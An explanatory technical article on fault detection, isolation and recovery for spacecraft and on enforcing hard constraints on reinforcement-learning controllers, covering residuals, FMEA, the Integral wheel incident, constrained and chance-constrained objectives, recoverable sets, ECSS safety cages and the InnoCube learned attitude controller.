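# Fault detection, isolation and recovery as hard constraints on learned controllers

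## Fault handling and learned controllers

Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is the logic that protects a machine when one of its parts breaks. Spacecraft, aircraft and industrial plants all use it in some form. Detection establishes that something has gone wrong, isolation identifies the part responsible, and recovery returns the machine to operation, or at least to a state in which it can remain until help arrives. Engineers write this logic by hand and test it against a list of faults they drew up beforehand.

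To build a learned controller, designers choose a numerical measure of success, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its commands score well on that measure. Nobody writes the resulting rule for turning measurements into commands. When the controller runs on the same machine as hand-written fault-handling logic, their commands can conflict, so someone has to decide in advance which takes priority. Where a wrong command can destroy the machine or hurt people, the cautious choice is to let the hand-written logic override the controller.

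### Detection, isolation and recovery

A *fault* is a defect in a component, such as a worn bearing, a broken wire or a memory bit with the wrong value. An *error* is the incorrect condition that results inside the system, such as a false speed reading in the computer's memory. A *failure* is the loss of a function that the system needs, as when a satellite can no longer keep its antenna pointed at the Earth. ECSS (2017), the European body for space standards, describes the same progression in its handbook on software dependability. A fault can be present for years without causing harm, and FDIR succeeds if it interrupts the progression before a failure occurs.

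The simplest way to detect a fault is a limit check, which compares a measurement with fixed bounds. A subtler way uses a *residual*, the measured value minus the value that a model predicts:

e(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel inside a satellite. When the motor speeds the wheel up, the satellite's body turns the other way, so a few wheels are enough to point the satellite. Suppose a wheel may run at up to 4,000 revolutions per minute and the controller has commanded it to hold 2,000, but the motor loses power and the wheel coasts down to 1,900. A limit check doesn't detect the fault because 1,900 is well inside the allowed range, but the residual is already −100 and growing in magnitude. The software raises an alarm once the residual has stayed beyond a threshold for a set time. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

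One residual rarely identifies the faulty component, but several together often do. For example, a satellite can compare its measured wheel speed with the speed that the motor commands should have produced. It can also compare the turning rate from its gyroscopes with the rate that the measured wheel speeds imply. Finally, it can compare the orientation from its star tracker, a camera that recognises star patterns, with the orientation that the gyroscope readings add up to. In a simplified model, each fault disturbs a different subset of these comparisons.

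| Fault | Wheel speed vs motor command | Turning rate vs wheel speeds | Star tracker vs gyroscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel motor loses power | disturbed | normal | normal |
| Wheel speed sensor fails | disturbed | disturbed | normal |
| Gyroscope drifts | normal | disturbed | disturbed |
| Star tracker fails | normal | normal | disturbed |
| Thruster leaks | normal | disturbed | normal |

Each of the five faults produces a different pattern, so the software can identify a fault by looking up its pattern. The lookup is unreliable when two faults occur at once. For example, a dead wheel motor and a leaking thruster together produce exactly the same pattern as a failed speed sensor.

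Reggio, Bergner and Hirth (2018), in *Generic AOCS/GNC Techniques & Design Framework for FDIR*, built a tool for the European Space Agency (ESA) that determines which residuals a spacecraft has to compute on board and which patterns identify each fault. How much diagnosis a mission needs depends on what the spacecraft must do after a fault. Detection is enough if it only has to reach safety (*fail-safe*), but a spacecraft that must keep working (*fail-operational*) also needs isolation, because it can't replace a faulty unit without knowing which one it is.

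The mildest recovery is a switch to a spare unit. If there is no equivalent spare, engineers can reconfigure the system to work with the remaining units. NASA's Swift telescope lost one of its six reaction wheels on 18 January 2022 and suspended its pointed observations. NASA's *The Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory* (2022) reported in early February that the team was moving to a five-wheel configuration. Pointed observations resumed on 17 February, according to GCN (2022), NASA's alert network for astronomers. The team waited to restore the telescope's automatic response to gamma-ray bursts until it had more experience of how the craft turned on five wheels.

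On the first evening, Swift entered a *safe mode*, a reduced operating state in which a system can wait for diagnosis or repair. A spacecraft in safe mode typically switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels to the Sun and listens for commands from the ground.

Designers order these responses so that the smallest adequate one comes first. On ESA's Solar Orbiter, the first level is correction within the faulty unit itself. If that fails, the central software at the second level reconfigures the subsystem or switches to a spare. Alarms at the third and fourth levels restart the main computer or switch to its backup, and they can put the whole spacecraft into its most basic protective mode. Ground controllers are the fifth level. Each higher level interrupts more of the mission's work, so a minor fault such as a noisy sensor should not trigger safe mode.

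### Where the fault list comes from

None of this works for a fault that no one thought to list. The list usually comes from *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which engineers go through a design item by item and ask how each could fail and what would follow. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes the version used for NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere behind a heat shield, often out of contact with the Earth.

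Each line of the analysis listed an item, one way it could fail, the possible causes, the phase of flight, and the effects on the item, its subsystem and the mission. The team also asked whether the failure could let direct sunlight reach the unprotected parts, a question specific to this spacecraft. Each line then received a severity rating from 1 (injury, death or loss of the spacecraft) to 4 (insignificant or no loss to the mission's objectives). Faults in the hazard monitoring had their own categories, because a failed monitor does no visible harm until the hazard occurs.

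Further columns recorded whether the fault was observable, which measurement would reveal it, what should respond, and how long detection and response would take. Entries like these determine the limits. Detection and response together must take less time than the fault takes to cause lasting damage, and the alarm must trip early enough for the response to finish before then. For example, when Solar Orbiter is close to the Sun, it must not point 2.3 degrees or more away from the Sun for more than 50 seconds after a fault.

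The Parker team also re-sorted the table by effect, so that each symptom was listed with its possible causes. That helps when there is no time for a diagnosis. Parker enters one of three safe modes under any of nine critical conditions, including low battery and overheating, without first diagnosing the cause. Jones and colleagues present this as protection against "unknown unknowns".

Practitioners acknowledge that FMEA normally considers one item at a time and so misses failures that happen in combination. The Parker analysts examined pairs of failed components only in very limited cases. An FMEA also goes out of date. The European standard for the method, ECSS (2009), lists support for FDIR design among the method's uses and requires an update whenever the design changes, so replacing a conventional controller with a trained network requires one.

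### One wheel fault from start to finish

On 22 September 2021, ESA's gamma-ray observatory Integral, in orbit since 2002, went through the whole sequence of fault detection, isolation and recovery, and one recovery step failed. Integral was steering with three of its four reaction wheels. Around midday, a charged particle disturbed the electronics of wheel 3 (a single event upset) and switched the wheel off. ESA's *Three hours to save Integral* (2021) tentatively traces the particle to the Earth's radiation belts.

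Friction in the bearing then slowed the wheel, as ESA's *News Archive 2021* (2021) recounts, and its momentum had to go somewhere. Without an outside torque the total stays constant:

J·ω + h = constant

Here J is the moment of inertia of the spacecraft's body, ω is its turning rate, and h is the momentum stored in the wheels. The body gains any momentum the wheels lose. The first symptom in the data was a small spike in the turning rate.

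*New Safe Mode for INTEGRAL Mission* (De Marco, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Integral carries failure detection electronics, separate from its main attitude computer, that compare attitude sensor readings with fixed limits. When the turn exceeded a limit, the electronics took the main computer out of the control loop and handed control to a second unit, whose task was to find the Sun and turn the solar panels towards it using the thrusters. This unit did not take into account that wheel 3 had caused the turn.

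But the thrusters were in poor condition. One had badly underperformed in May 2020, probably because nitrogen had seeped through a tank membrane and formed bubbles in the propellant. Engineers had since stopped using the thrusters in routine operations. They judged that enough propellant remained in the pipes for at least one more safe mode, but they were wrong, and Integral kept tumbling at about 1,000 arcseconds a second, close to 17 degrees a minute, on at least two axes. Its panels faced the Sun only intermittently, and the batteries were first estimated to last three hours.

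People carried out the rest of the rescue. They switched off the instruments, which gave them another two to three hours, and started the spare wheel, which absorbed part of the rotation. Then they commanded all the wheels to zero speed and calculated in real time how much momentum to give each one to turn the panels back to the Sun. The craft began tumbling again a few hours after the first rescue, possibly because the Earth had blocked the star tracker's view, and the team repeated the procedure. Observations resumed on 1 October.

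Fault detection worked as intended, but the safe mode used for recovery depended on hardware that had degraded since the mode was designed. The wheel fault and the weak thrusters were each survivable alone, and an analysis of one fault at a time would not reveal the danger of the combination. The flight team disabled the old safe mode immediately and had no replacement until December 2022, when a wheel-based version began running from the ground. ESA's *Integral's new safe mode activates for the first time* (2023) reported its first use. De Marco and colleagues chose to run the on-board version on the central computer rather than the attitude computer, so that an attitude computer failure would not also disable the safe mode.

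### A controller that comes from training

Integral's controllers follow hand-written equations. A classic attitude law sets the torque to −K₁θ − K₂ω, where θ is the pointing error and ω is the turning rate. It has two constants per axis, and an engineer can use them to calculate how the satellite will behave.

*Reinforcement learning* replaces the written law with a trained one. At each time step the machine is in some *state*: its orientation, its wheel speeds, the wear in its bearings. The sensors deliver an *observation*, which usually covers only part of that state. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the single letter s for "a state or observation", a common shorthand, but with faults the difference matters a good deal, since bearing wear belongs to the state and may appear in no observation at all. The *action* a is the command, here a torque for each wheel. The *reward*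 r is a number that scores the result, for instance minus the squared pointing error minus a small charge for torque. The *policy* π is the rule from observations to actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead gets a little over a third of the weight of an immediate reward.

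The program searches by trial and error. It runs the current policy with some randomness added, records which actions led to better totals than expected, adjusts the network's weights to make those actions more likely, and repeats, often for millions of steps. Early policies perform badly, so the trials take place in a simulator. Designers usually vary the simulated masses, delays and sensor noise to make the policy less dependent on any one setting. But training shapes the policy only for situations that the simulator produces. If no simulated wheel ever lost power, the network will still produce a command when a real one does, but that command will not have been tested in training.

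A learned controller's weights determine its behaviour completely, but inspecting them is not enough to learn how it behaves in a given region of inputs; someone has to compute its behaviour there. A small network with ten inputs, two layers of 64 units and four outputs has 5,124 adjustable numbers, and none of them corresponds to a quantity such as damping about the roll axis. In the common design where each unit is either off or passes its input on, the network follows one linear formula for each combination of active units. Its 128 units allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, though far fewer occur in practice, and two neighbouring observations can fall under different formulas.

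### Three dangers

A learned policy can cause harm even when all the hardware is healthy. The reward in the example above has no term for wheel speed, so a policy could score well while driving the wheels towards their limits. A penalty term would make this rarer but would not rule it out. Residuals are little help because the wheel follows its command and the measurements match the predictions, so every residual stays near zero even as the telescope turns towards the Sun. Catching a harmful command requires a limit on the command itself or on the resulting state.

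The hardware can also fail while the policy keeps issuing commands suited to a healthy machine. Hand-written controllers have this problem too. Simulations after the May 2020 incident showed that Integral's hand-written safe-mode controller could turn the spacecraft away from the Sun when a thruster underperformed. The outcome is harder to predict with a learned policy, which may use feedback to compensate for part of the loss or may send larger commands to an actuator that no longer responds. FDIR can detect the fault in the usual way, but detection doesn't help if the policy stays in command and its limits are still those of the undamaged machine.

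The last danger is a fault in the computation itself. The processor may deliver no command, or deliver it too late, after the satellite has moved. A watchdog timer, which raises an alarm unless the software resets it regularly, can fairly easily detect a processor that has stopped responding. Corrupted weights can be harder to detect. A particle like the one that switched off Integral's wheel can flip a bit in memory, and in the standard 32-bit number format one wrong bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. That error would probably be obvious at once, but a flip in a less significant bit might leave a policy whose commands look plausible and are slightly wrong.

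Existing analysis methods partly apply to learned controllers. ECSS treats software by function, so an analyst can enter "no torque command" or "wrong torque command" as failure modes of the policy. It assigns the software's reactions to hardware failures to a separate hardware-software interaction analysis. The column for causes is harder to fill in, because a harmful command from a healthy network may have no cause more specific than the training.

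Designers accept these dangers because some machines are hard to control with hand-written control laws. When the dynamics are strongly nonlinear or several goals compete, training can find a workable policy without anyone having to derive it. Running a small network takes a few thousand multiplications per command, often much less computation than solving an optimisation problem at every step. A policy trained on simulated faults might also handle some of the situations that now wait for a ground team. Learning may not be the only way to do this, since Integral's new safe mode is a set of conventional control laws.

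Machine learning has been slower to enter the FDIR logic itself. *Towards the standardization of FDIR in Europe* (Rosa, Radu and Girouart, 2024) reports that the working group revising Europe's FDIR handbook considered AI-based fault handling but left it out for the time being because results from ongoing research were still insufficient.

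## When a limit is a hard constraint

Fault-handling logic can override a learned policy only if someone has specified what the policy must not do. The machine-learning literature uses "constraint" for most ways of specifying this. Suppose a vehicle must not hit an obstacle. Its designers can penalize collisions in the reward, cap the average number of collisions, bound the probability of a collision, or check every command before the vehicle carries it out. Only checking every command gives a *hard constraint*, a limit that the system enforces, under stated assumptions, whatever the policy outputs.

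In the table, r is the reward at each step and c is a cost, here 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

| Form of the limit | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | maximise E[Σ(r − λc)] | collisions that earn more reward than they cost |
| Cap on expected cost | E[Σc] ≤ ξ | collisions, while the average stays at or below ξ |
| Bound on probability | P(any violation in an episode) ≤ δ | collisions in a fraction δ of episodes |
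| Limit on every command | no command may lead to a violation | no collision while the assumptions hold |

### Penalties, averages and probabilities

A penalty lets a policy trade collisions for progress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision penalty of −100, which a policy may still incur if the expected reward elsewhere is greater. If a shortcut earns 2 extra points and ends in a collision once in 100 trips, the penalty subtracts an average of 1 point per trip, so taking the shortcut still increases the expected reward. Raising the penalty to 10,000 removes the advantage of this shortcut, but not of one that earns the same 2 points and ends in a collision once in 10,000 trips. Penalties remain popular partly because, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, they need no explicit model of the machine or its surroundings; the policy learns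 about danger from experience.

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps the cost separate from the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ ξ

where ξ is the cap and γ the discount factor. Many algorithms get there by way of a penalty after all. They subtract λc from the reward, raise λ while the measured average cost is above the cap, and lower it when the cost is below. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty but does have to choose a tolerable average.

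A cap of 0.001 on expected cost can still allow a policy that sometimes destroys the vehicle. With γ = 1, a policy that destroys the vehicle in one episode out of 1,000 and drives perfectly in the other 999 has an expected cost of 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001, so it satisfies the cap. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a temperature limit in process control, where the cap gives a statistical guarantee but does not prohibit individual violations.

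Averages are even less informative about individual episodes when the amount of damage can vary. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each move left adds one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and moving right stops both from accumulating. With a strict limit of 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units. With a limit of 5 on *expected* damage, the policy used for comparison goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. The average reward and damage are the same, but a sixth of the episodes end with no damage and about a third end with more than 5 units.

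Discounting loosens the cap further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts 0.0066 times as much as one at step 0, so a policy could collide at step 500 in 15% of episodes and still meet a cap of 0.001. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on this effect in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They choose the cost of an unsafe step so that, without discounting, the cap guarantees a violation probability of at most δ per episode. Discounting multiplies this limit by the average of γ⁻ᵏ over the episode, which is about 30 for 501 steps at γ = 0.99. Tightening the cap by the same factor restores the guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. Even so, discounting combined with a smoothed cost worked better in their robot experiments.

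A *chance constraint* bounds the probability directly:

P( every state in the episode is within the limits ) ≥ 1 − δ

If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, capping the probability of a violation at δ is the same as capping the undiscounted expected cost at δ. The two conditions differ when violations last or vary in size. If a motor overheats in one episode out of 1,000 and stays hot for 100 steps, the violation probability is 0.001, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1. In general, capping the expected number of unsafe steps at δ also keeps the violation probability at or below δ, but the reverse doesn't hold (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) nevertheless describes chance constraints as stronger, because they restrict the distribution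 of the total cost and not only its mean. That seems right for accumulated damage, as in the left-or-right example.

The strength of a probabilistic limit also depends on what the probability is counted over. Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy that flies a spacecraft from one camera position to the next around a satellite without entering a forbidden sphere. Their "chance constraint" caps the expected fraction of transfers that enter the sphere. At their strictest setting, 0.01, up to one in five inspections of 20 transfers could include a violation. By contrast, the limit on planned fuel use is hard, because before each choice the software removes every transfer whose planned thrust would exceed the limit per manoeuvre or the fuel remaining.

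### Checking each command

Penalties, caps and chance constraints influence which policy training produces, but they cannot stop a command once the policy is running. They don't make training safe either. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) come with no safety guarantee while the policy is still learning. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) list no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning and call CMDP constraints soft. Wachi and colleagues describe training problems that require a violation probability of zero, but this requirement applies to the training algorithm, and the finished network may not meet it.

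A hard constraint needs a component outside the network that checks each command and can replace it. For limits on the command itself, this component is simple. If a torque command u must lie between −1 and 1, the component can output max(−1, min(1, u)), which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls hard clamping. Limits on the state are much harder to enforce, because the command that makes a violation unavoidable may come long before the violation.

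### Admissible and recoverable states

Let x be the state of the machine, and let each limit be a function φᵢ that is zero or positive while the limit is respected. The *admissible set* contains all states in which every limit is currently respected:

A = { x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M }

Consider a vehicle that cannot steer. It approaches an obstacle at speed v from a distance d and can brake at a rate of at most a. The only limit is d ≥ 0. If v = 10 m/s, a = 1 m/s² and d = 20 m, the vehicle is in the admissible set, yet no command can prevent the collision. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the vehicle can avoid the obstacle only if

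d ≥ v²/(2a)

which comes to 50 m.

The *recoverable set* R contains the admissible states from which some available sequence of commands keeps every limit respected from then on. Let U be the set of commands that the actuators can deliver and f(x, u) the state that follows command u. R is the largest subset of A with this property:

for every x in R, some u in U gives f(x, u) in R

Control theorists call any set with this property *control invariant*. Hobbs and colleagues call A the constraint set and R the viability kernel. For the vehicle, R consists of the states with d ≥ v²/(2a).

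R appears on both sides of the condition, which is easy to get wrong. A command is acceptable if the next state is in R, not merely in A. Suppose a monitor runs ten times a second and checks only whether the next state is admissible. At 10 m/s the vehicle covers 1 m between checks, so the monitor accepts a command to keep going at 50 m, 20 m and 2 m from the obstacle. It first rejects the command when the obstacle is about 1 m away, and full braking from there reduces the speed at impact only to 9.9 m/s.

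The correct monitor tests the stopping margin, m = d − v²/(2a), and accepts a command only if the margin will still be zero or more at the next check. At 50.5 m and 10 m/s the margin is 0.5 m. Holding the speed for a tenth of a second would leave 49.5 m where 50 m are necessary, so the monitor rejects the command. Full braking reduces the speed to 9.9 m/s and the distance to 49.505 m, and the distance necessary at the new speed is 49.005 m. The margin is 0.5 m again. This is no coincidence: with full braking over an interval τ, the new margin is

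d − vτ + aτ²/2 − (v − aτ)²/(2a) = d − v²/(2a)

so braking never uses up any margin. A vehicle that starts in R therefore always has at least one acceptable command, which is what invariance requires. Barrier functions, the basis of many filters for learned controllers, generalise this kind of margin to other machines.

Some published work uses the weaker check. Könighofer and colleagues describe earlier runtime enforcement methods that change a system's behaviour only at the point where it would violate its specification, and they warn that this may be too late for a learning system. *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025), a paper on controllers that plan several steps ahead, distinguishes the two conditions. It calls a command one-step feasible if the next state is admissible, and it requires further conditions to show that the policy will never run out of such commands.

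For a machine with many interacting parts, R is usually too hard to compute exactly. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) suggests working with a smaller invariant set that is easier to define. Any control invariant subset of A gives the same guarantee, but its size affects performance. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) observe in *The Safety Filter* that a robot can avoid every collision by never moving, though such a robot would be useless.

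### From a failure rate to a limit

A monitor can check a command against the stopping-distance limit d ≥ v²/(2a), but not against a reliability requirement. For example, Hobbs and colleagues cite the aviation threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. Engineers have to translate such a rate into quantities that the machine can measure.

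Engineers first divide the permitted failure rate among the components, then determine how each component's failure rate depends on how the machine operates. Suppose a wheel motor may fail at most once in a million hours. In tests it fails 0.25 times per million hours at 40 °C, and the rate doubles with every further 10 °C, so it reaches the permitted maximum at 60 °C. If the thermometer can be wrong by 1 °C and the motor heats up by another 2 °C after the torque is cut, the monitor has to intervene at 57 °C. If a component's failure rate rises with speed, engineers can derive a speed limit in the same way. The system enforces the temperature limit directly, but whether this keeps the failure rate within the permitted maximum depends on how accurate the test data are.

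Redundancy can also become a limit. Suppose a satellite needs three working wheels to control its orientation, each wheel has a 1% chance of failing in the next month, and the requirement allows a 0.1% chance of losing control. With four working wheels, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.06%, which is acceptable. With three, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%. The monitor might therefore let the satellite turn its telescope to within a few degrees of the Sun only while four wheels work. The calculation assumes that the wheels fail independently, which may not be true if they share a power supply.

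Wear is more awkward because no single command exceeds the limit. Every time a wheel reverses direction its bearing wears a little, and a bearing rated for 10,000 reversals can tolerate any particular one of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a related distinction for drones: collision avoidance applies in every state, while a battery reserve may apply to the mission as a whole. To enforce a total, the system has to keep a running budget. Let η be the wear that remains, ξ the total allowed and cₜ the wear that the command at step t causes:

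η₀ = ξ,  ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ − cₜ

Wachi and colleagues prove that the total stays within ξ exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ at every step. Their version includes a discount factor, which is inappropriate here because past wear does not diminish.

The budget has to be part of the state. Two wheels can have the same speed and temperature while one has made 200 reversals and the other 9,995, and a command that is harmless for the first may be unacceptable for the second. A policy that doesn't receive η as an input cannot learn to ration reversals. The stored value must also survive a computer restart, because restarting the computer is one of the recovery steps on a spacecraft such as Solar Orbiter.

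Checking only that cₜ ≤ ηₜ repeats the vehicle monitor's mistake, because it tests only whether the next state is admissible. If entering safe mode can take up to ten reversals, the policy must always leave ten available, so the recoverable set requires η ≥ 10 during normal operation. Designers may also want to release the budget gradually, for instance five reversals a day over five years. Otherwise a policy could stay within the hard limit and still wear out the wheel in the first month.

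### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee that the vehicle never hits the obstacle is proved for a model in which the brakes deliver 1 m/s² and the monitor knows v and d exactly and acts instantly. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. If a wet road reduces braking to 0.8 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that starts to brake 50 m from the obstacle hits it at about 4.5 m/s.

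The usual remedy is to assume a range of values instead of a single one. Hsu and colleagues define a *robust* control invariant set, where the chosen command must keep the state inside the set under every disturbance within a stated bound. In the example, the controller must plan for the weakest braking expected, and each further uncertainty increases the distance needed.

| Assumption | Distance needed at a measured 10 m/s |
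|---|---|
| Ideal model | 50 m |
| Braking may be as weak as 0.8 m/s² | 62.5 m |
| True speed may also be 2% higher than measured | 65.0 m |
| Braking may also start 0.5 s late | 70.1 m |
| Distance reading may also be 1 m too long | 71.1 m |

Larger margins don't cover every sensor or timing problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, plans a path through it and responds too late to stop. If the monitor uses the same wrong position for the obstacle, it will overestimate the margin. The monitor's computing time also adds to the delay. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a method that analyses commands while the machine runs but has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so it suits only machines that can safely wait for the result.

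A set R computed for healthy brakes is wrong once the brakes weaken, much as Integral's safe mode no longer suited its weak thrusters. Engineers therefore have to compute a new set in advance for each such fault.

A constraint can be hard even though it depends on many conditions. Hsu and colleagues, answering a similar objection, say that safety guarantees were never claims of absolute safety, but statements of the conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified class of failures. A chance constraint with δ = 0.001 permits violations even when every assumption is true, whereas a system with a hard constraint violates the limit only if an assumption is false. The probability of violating a hard constraint thus depends on how likely the assumptions are to fail. If braking drops below 0.8 m/s² once in a million hours of driving, just when the vehicle needs it, the hard constraint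 cannot support a claim of one collision in a billion hours, even if the proof is correct. The safety case therefore needs evidence for each assumption.

Some test programmes leave a large margin inside the limits they have assumed. The US Air Force tests new autonomy software on a Learjet and on the X-62A, a modified fighter. According to *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), the monitors on these aircraft use limits tighter than what the aircraft can do, such as a speed limit below its maximum speed. If the software takes the aircraft outside these limits, a human pilot takes over while there is still room to recover.

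## Rules that limit or block commands

The simplest way to enforce a hard constraint is to put a short list of fixed rules between the policy and the actuators. Each rule compares a quantity with a threshold and has one consequence. Engineers can read the whole list and test every rule.

### Five kinds of rule

Hard clamping, also called *clipping*, can change the direction of the combined torque when several actuators work together. Suppose a policy outputs torques of 3 and 1 about two perpendicular axes, and the limit on each is 1. Clipping each torque separately gives 1 and 1, so the combined torque points 45 degrees from the first axis instead of 18. Scaling both torques by the same factor, to 1 and 0.33, keeps the direction but reduces the torque on the second axis. Designers can defend either choice, but they should test the policy with the method that will be used in flight.

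A *rate limit* restricts how much a command may change from one step to the next:

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ + max(−r, min(r, aₜ − uₜ₋₁))

Here aₜ is the policy's command, uₜ is the command that reaches the actuator and r is the largest permitted change. Rate limits protect gears and valves from jolts. They also limit the effect of a single absurd output, such as one caused by a memory error that lasts one step, because the command can change by at most r. But they delay sensible commands too. If a rate limit lets the braking in the earlier vehicle example grow by only 0.5 m/s² each second, full braking takes two seconds to reach and the stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from 50 m to 59.8 m. A rate limit meant to protect the brakes can therefore cause a collision unless engineers include it when they compute the stopping margin.

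An *interlock* blocks a command until a condition is met. A railway signal, for example, can't show "clear" until the points ahead are in position, and a spacecraft might keep a thruster valve shut until the thruster is warm. When a policy chooses from a list of options, software can do the same by removing the forbidden ones before it chooses, which researchers call *action masking*.

A *timeout* cancels a command that the policy hasn't renewed within, say, two seconds, or ends a whole activity after a fixed period. Since it needs only a working clock, it still protects the machine when every other sensor is wrong. Designers have to decide what happens when a command expires. A thruster should close its valve, but an aircraft shouldn't cut its throttle during take-off.

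Finally, a *shutdown rule* switches the policy off when a measurement crosses a limit. Such rules usually latch, meaning the policy stays off until a person resets it. Otherwise the machine could repeatedly restart the policy and violate the limit again.

Most of these rules can be implemented in software or hardware. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) suggests an electrical switch that trips if a learned component's choice would drive too much current through a circuit. Because the switch is separate, it can still act when the processor has crashed or its memory is corrupt, whereas software on the same processor can't be relied on to do so.

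### A railway precedent

Industry has long put rules around components that nobody fully trusts. One of the first published examples is Elektra, an electronic railway interlocking described in a 1991 paper that ECSS cites. Elektra had a logic channel that issued commands and a safety channel that checked whether they were suitable. The safety channel was a rule-based expert system, a program that applies a stored list of "if-then" rules. The developers used different programming styles for the two channels so that the same mistake was less likely to appear in both.

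Neither channel was a learned policy, so Elektra is evidence that the two-channel arrangement suits an industrial control system, but it doesn't show how often a neural network's commands would violate the rules. Later authors called the checking channel a "safety bag" or "safety monitor" and applied it to autonomous spacecraft software, experimental cars and a mobile robot with an arm. In 2024, ECSS listed Elektra among the predecessors of its own version, the *safety cage*.

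### The safety cage

ECSS defines a safety cage as a set of safety rules that maintain a set of safety invariants to block every path to a catastrophic state. A *safety invariant* is a condition under which the system can still avoid the hazard, and catastrophe follows once the system has gone beyond it. The invariant should therefore describe recoverable states, as the braking vehicle's stopping margin does. *Warning states* lie just inside the boundary, where the system is still safe but needs correction. ECSS gives the example of a component that is hotter than its best operating range for performance but not yet hot enough to cause critical damage.

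A *safety rule* links a condition to a scripted response, which uses one or more *interventions*. An intervention can be an *inhibition*, which prevents a change of state, for instance by refusing a command to turn up a heater. It can also be an *action*, which forces a change, such as switching the heater off.

Inhibition is enough only if the system would remain safe without further commands. If a vehicle is approaching an obstacle at 10 m/s, blocking acceleration won't prevent the collision, so the vehicle must brake. A satellite turning towards the Sun likewise keeps turning when the torque stops. Machines with momentum generally need forced actions, and the rule has to trigger early enough for the action to take effect. ECSS requires monitoring "with sufficient means and cadence" to prevent the violation.

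To design a cage, engineers start from the failure modes in the FMEA and ask three questions about each one:

1. Which interventions could stop this failure from spreading?
2. Which rules should govern those interventions, including the monitoring, so that the result works and engineers can verify it?
3. Which intervention restricts the learned component least and is easiest to build?

ECSS applies the questions to a lunar lander. A learned model estimates the distance to the surface, and the estimate determines when the engines fire to slow the descent. The lander crashes if they fire too late. Firing too early burns more fuel and makes the descent slower, which the lander can survive with enough fuel in reserve. Late firing therefore most needs an intervention. It could result from a broken sensor or from a model trained on too few examples of the present conditions.

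For the first question, ECSS proposes one or two spare laser rangefinders, or a camera as a different source of information. The lander could also run a conventional algorithm to estimate the same distance, and software could check whether the incoming data resemble the training data. For the second question, ECSS turns these options into rules. With three rangefinders, the software can vote on their readings. With one learned and one conventional estimate, it compares the two every time and, if they diverge, uses the resemblance check to decide which to favour. A variant elsewhere in the handbook gives the conventional estimate more weight as the lander nears the ground. For the third question, ECSS asks whether the mission can carry the extra hardware, whether the computer can run the extra software in time, and whether enough data exist to train a model on camera images. These criteria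 cover how easy each option is to build but barely address how much it would restrict the learned model.

Given the difference between the two errors, an even simpler rule is to act on the lower of the two distances. If the learned model estimates 1,200 m, the conventional algorithm estimates 900 m, and the true distance is 1,200 m, the lander slows down 300 m too early. Covering those 300 m at a steady 10 m/s takes 30 seconds. Holding that speed against lunar gravity of 1.62 m/s² uses enough fuel to change the lander's speed by about 49 m/s, which designers can include in the fuel budget. But if the conventional algorithm were stuck at zero, the lander would fire its engines at once and empty its tanks, so even this rule needs a limit on how far apart the estimates may be.

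ECSS describes a similar cage for a spacecraft approaching another one in orbit. An image-recognition model estimates the distance, and a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines a model of the motion with measurements, calculates the range where the estimate should lie. If the estimate falls outside that range, the cage raises an alarm, and the ordinary FDIR logic then either falls back on the other sensors or commands a manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

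Both examples concern a learned *estimate*, which designers can check against a second estimate of the same quantity. A learned *controller* is harder to check this way because two different torques may both be good choices. Safeguards for a controller therefore rely mainly on limits, as an experiment on a small German satellite shows.

### LeLaR and the InnoCube satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite in the "3U" format, about 10 cm square and 30 cm long. The University of Würzburg developed it with the Technische Universität Berlin, and it reached orbit on 14 January 2025. Later that year, an AI-based attitude controller oriented the satellite in orbit, which Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeLaR* as a first for any spacecraft. *World Premiere in Space* (University of Würzburg, 2025) puts the federal funding for the project at about €430,000.

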